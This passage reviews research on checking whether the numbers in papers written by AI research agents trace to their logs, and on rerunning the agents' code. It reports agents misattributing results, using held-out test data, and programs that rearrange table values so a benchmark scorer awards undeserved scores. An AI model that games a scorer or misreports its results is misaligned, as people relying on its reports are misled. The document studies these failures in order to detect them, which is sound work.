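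Astra was both the judge and the most successful agent, so its grading could be biased. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12, while Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest failures in the papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models. The order therefore doesn't seem to come from Astra favoring its own company, but the pass rate clearly depends on the judge.

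### Invented or misattributed?

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the judge's verdicts on individual criteria to test whether such failures are fabrication, as people often describe them. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values, where an agent writes a result into the code instead of computing it. In one typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

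They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Leaving out settings and extraction errors, 211 were real claims:

- 158 were traceable to the right result.
- 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, such as another experiment, metric or run.
- 6 appeared nowhere in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the files. The share was 81% after weighting the sample to represent all claims in the papers.

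These counts alone don't rule out chance matches. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. At that rate, about 47 of 53 invented numbers would also have matched.

The better evidence that these numbers were not invented comes from the results they matched. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. Invented numbers would be less likely to match such closely related results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that only a few numbers matched something unrelated. In one case, a paper gave the overhead of a quantum circuit as a factor of 1.57, and the matching entry was the running time of a step, 1.57 seconds.

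### The context score and the decoy test

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no language model and tries to find the right entry, not just any entry with the same digits. In a paper, it reads every number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. As evidence, it accepts only result files and logs, not the agent's notes, code or drafts.

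The checker first collects every entry that rounds to the claimed number, and sets aside those in bulk data, such as very long lists. It then compares the words around the claim with the words that label each remaining entry, such as its file name and column header. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words labelling the entry, the context score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

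Suppose the claim has 16 context words and the entry has six. If they share four words, there are 18 different words in total, and the score is 4 / (√18 × √16) ≈ 0.24. If they share only one word, the score is about 0.05. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

A wrong number could still match an entry with a suitable label by chance, so the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, nearby values that differ only in the last digits. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749. The checker certifies the claim only if it has a higher context score than every decoy.

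Two numbers from the agents' papers show how this works:

| | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper reports | The entropy of half a chain in a quantum simulation, in bits | The result of a model that uses raw sensor data |
| Matching entries | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | An entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with the value 0.87487 | A configuration setting |
| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
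| Checker's verdict | Certified, because no decoy scored as high | Not certified, because the score is below 0.12 |
| Human label | Traceable | Wrong source |

A simple search of the files would have accepted both.

### How well the checker worked

The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84 to 97%). On submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had held back until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

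The table shows what each part contributed. The last column gives the share of deliberately wrong numbers that each rule would accept.

| Rule | Claims accepted | Traceable | Wrong numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87.4% |
| Context score only | 103 | 95 (92%) | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 (87%) | 3.8% |
| Both | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1.3% |

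Adding the decoy test to the context score didn't improve precision on the agents' real claims, and it lost 17 traceable ones. It helped only with wrong numbers that match by chance. Someone worried mainly about misattribution could leave it out, but it is valuable if an agent might be inventing results.

The checker certified only 23% of claims. Of the 31 held-out claims it didn't certify, 19 were still traceable, or 57% after weighting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that it had missed in an earlier sample. For 18, another entry had scored higher than the right one. For 13, the right entry had scored just under the limit, often because the sentence contained several numbers. The other six came from dense tables in which neighbouring values had almost identical labels.

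They also ran the checker on every submission they could process, and 99 of these had claims to check. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other agents. Astra's figure comes from four papers with 113 numbers.

Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the benchmark's judge, but only 14% of its numbers were certified. For each paper, the judge applied about 2.4 criteria on traceable numbers, so it may have checked only the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of Opus's uncertified claims and found that some were traceable, while others were calculations the model had made while writing and never saved.

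### Compared with Claude as a judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the human annotators' instructions, each claim's context, and the three best entries the checker had found. They compared the two on 129 claims they hadn't used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| | Claims accepted | Traceable | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
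| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Claude and the checker were equally precise, but Claude found far more of the traceable claims. Of the 211 claims, 53 were unsupported numbers. Claude accepted 19 of these, and the checker accepted seven.

The checker and Claude work best together. The checker certified five claims that Claude rejected, and all five were unsupported. Claude accepted 50 that the checker didn't certify, and 40 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. It would also make sense to have the model review the certified claims, since Claude caught five errors among them. However, Claude had no access to the files, so its results depend on the checker's search.

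The evidence has several weaknesses:

- The samples are small, especially the 60 held-out claims.
- Both annotators were authors of the paper. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims that both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims, 25% of the labels changed, all of them to "wrong source". The true precision may therefore be somewhat lower.
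- All the papers come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences.
- The checker could not finish 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large. Agents may report numbers differently in very large projects.
- The checker skips whole numbers, so it would miss the paper with 400 rounds of training instead of 320.

### Tracing a number and repeating the experiment

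A certified number matches an entry in the agent's files, but the checker doesn't run the experiment again. Repeating an experiment can mean either running the same code or doing a new study.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the number to a log | A run recorded this value for this quantity | The code may have measured the wrong thing, or the log may be false |
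| Run the same code again | The code still produces this value | Any flaw in the code or data will recur |
| Do a new study | The finding holds under new conditions | The original paper may still have misreported its own result |

Researchers normally set some data aside for a final test, and a model tuned on those data will look better than it is. *Into the Unknown* reports that the judge flagged 23 submissions for using such data during development. Their scores could match the logs and be the same on every run but still be too high.

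### Evidence tags in ScientistOne

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a research agent from Google that records the source of each claim as it writes. It first drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a log line, a score file, a reference or another stored result. Fixed rules then check that

- the reported score matches the best run,
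- every baseline comes from the literature notes or has the label "estimated", and
- every file named in a tag exists.

A language model looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and the system rewrites the outline until the problems are gone or stop decreasing. The system then writes the paper, and a final verifier compares each claim in the draft with its source.

This verifier extracted 639 numerical claims from 15 papers and matched 627 (98.1%) to the cited log line. Most of the 12 failures were the verifier's own errors, such as reading the subscript k − 1 in a formula as the number −1. Meng and colleagues found at most four real mismatches.

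The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the verifier accepts differences of up to 5%. A paper could have reported one task's best score of 26.26 as 27.5 and passed. The verifier also checks each claim only against the line the writer chose, so a claim passes if that line has a similar number for a different quantity, much like a wrongly tagged figure in Proof-Carrying Numbers.

Meng and colleagues also ran the submitted code again, which is a stronger test. They compared 15 papers from each of five research agents on five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud regions. They left one problem out of the score test because its scores depend on the hardware. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more if the scores varied a lot between runs.

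| Agent | Score matched when the code ran again | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but running its submitted code gave 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment with a different version of the code. Searching the logs for 25.39 would have missed the error because the number appears there.

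An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1. The agent had calculated a different quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. The paper compared this figure with a baseline calculated in the same way, so the paper was internally consistent.

A run can fail for reasons other than a misreported score. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because they needed helper files that weren't included. Two of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures occurred because its code used different settings in the new environment.

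Reproducing a score doesn't show that it was deserved. One ScientistOne program, like programs from two other agents, rearranged the values in a table in a way that the benchmark's scorer didn't detect, so rerunning it gives the same undeserved score. Only one of five language-model judges flagged this program, so it doesn't count as a violation in the audit.

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne and adapted the other four agents to these problems. They note that those agents' developers might have got better results. The problems also suit this kind of check because each has a single score and a program that calculates it, while much of biology, for example, has neither.

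### Running the code during peer review

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system that helps human reviewers check a paper's claims. It uses GPT-5.5 to search the literature, examine derivations and read any available code. For some claims, it also runs that code. A run counts as evidence only if it uses

- the same dataset and the same part of it,
- the same metric, calculated in the same way, and
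- the same model

as the claim. If the code fails, FactReview may fix problems such as missing software or wrong file paths in up to three rounds of repair. It may not change the model, the data or the evaluation, because it could then keep adjusting the experiment until the numbers agreed.

One of the papers, on generating 3D city scenes from text, reported an FID score of 368.72, where lower is better. Two runs gave 392.46 and 390.18, and FactReview found nothing in the settings to explain the gap. It marked the claim "Questioned", which means the authors might still be able to resolve the doubt. When FactReview ran the program with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", the program passed the same description to its image generator both times, which casts doubt on the claim that users can control the scene with text.

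Getting research code to run was the main obstacle. Of the 300 papers in the evaluation, 28 had code available:

| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code available | 28 |
| Software and data ready | 19 |
| At least one experiment finished | 14 |
| The needed number recovered | 11 |
| The result matched the claim's conditions | 8 |

Running code produced usable evidence for fewer than 3% of the papers, so FactReview's overall results come mostly from its other checks. It wrongly labelled 6.8% of problematic claims as supported. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, did so for 15.3% with the same instructions and budget. But FactReview recognised slightly fewer of the sound claims, 77.6% against 81.7%. On the 28 papers with code, the share of problematic claims that FactReview labelled as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0% when it did not run the code.

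Using a program to assign verdicts made a larger difference. In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then applies fixed rules to assign the verdict. When Yue and colleagues had a language model assign the verdicts instead, using the same evidence and written rules, the rate of claims wrongly marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

FactReview also helped human reviewers. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers under three conditions, and no student reviewed the same paper twice. They found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes on their own, 7.1 in 34 minutes with a report from Codex, and 9.4 in 25 minutes with one from FactReview. The times don't include producing the reports. The comparison may also favor FactReview, because its own software proposed the first list of claims, which annotators then corrected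 and extended.

Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes a more radical change called code-first peer review. Authors would submit their code, data and a short list of claims, each linked to the script that should support it. The journal or conference would run the scripts and generate a report for the reviewers. Authors could change the report only by changing the code or the list of claims.

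In Chen's invented example, the authors of a network scheduling method make three claims:

- The method reduces delays. The script runs five times and supports this, but only on artificial traffic, so the report limits the claim to those conditions.
- It keeps up its speed when the network loses data. One of the competing methods crashes at the highest loss rate, so the report marks the claim as partly supported.
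- It works in real 5G networks. The authors supplied no script or data for this, so the report marks it as unsupported.

Nobody has built this system yet. It would move the work of getting code to run from reviewers to authors, who know the code best. That could prevent many of the failures that FactReview ran into, but studies with confidential data or very expensive experiments would still need another way to provide evidence.
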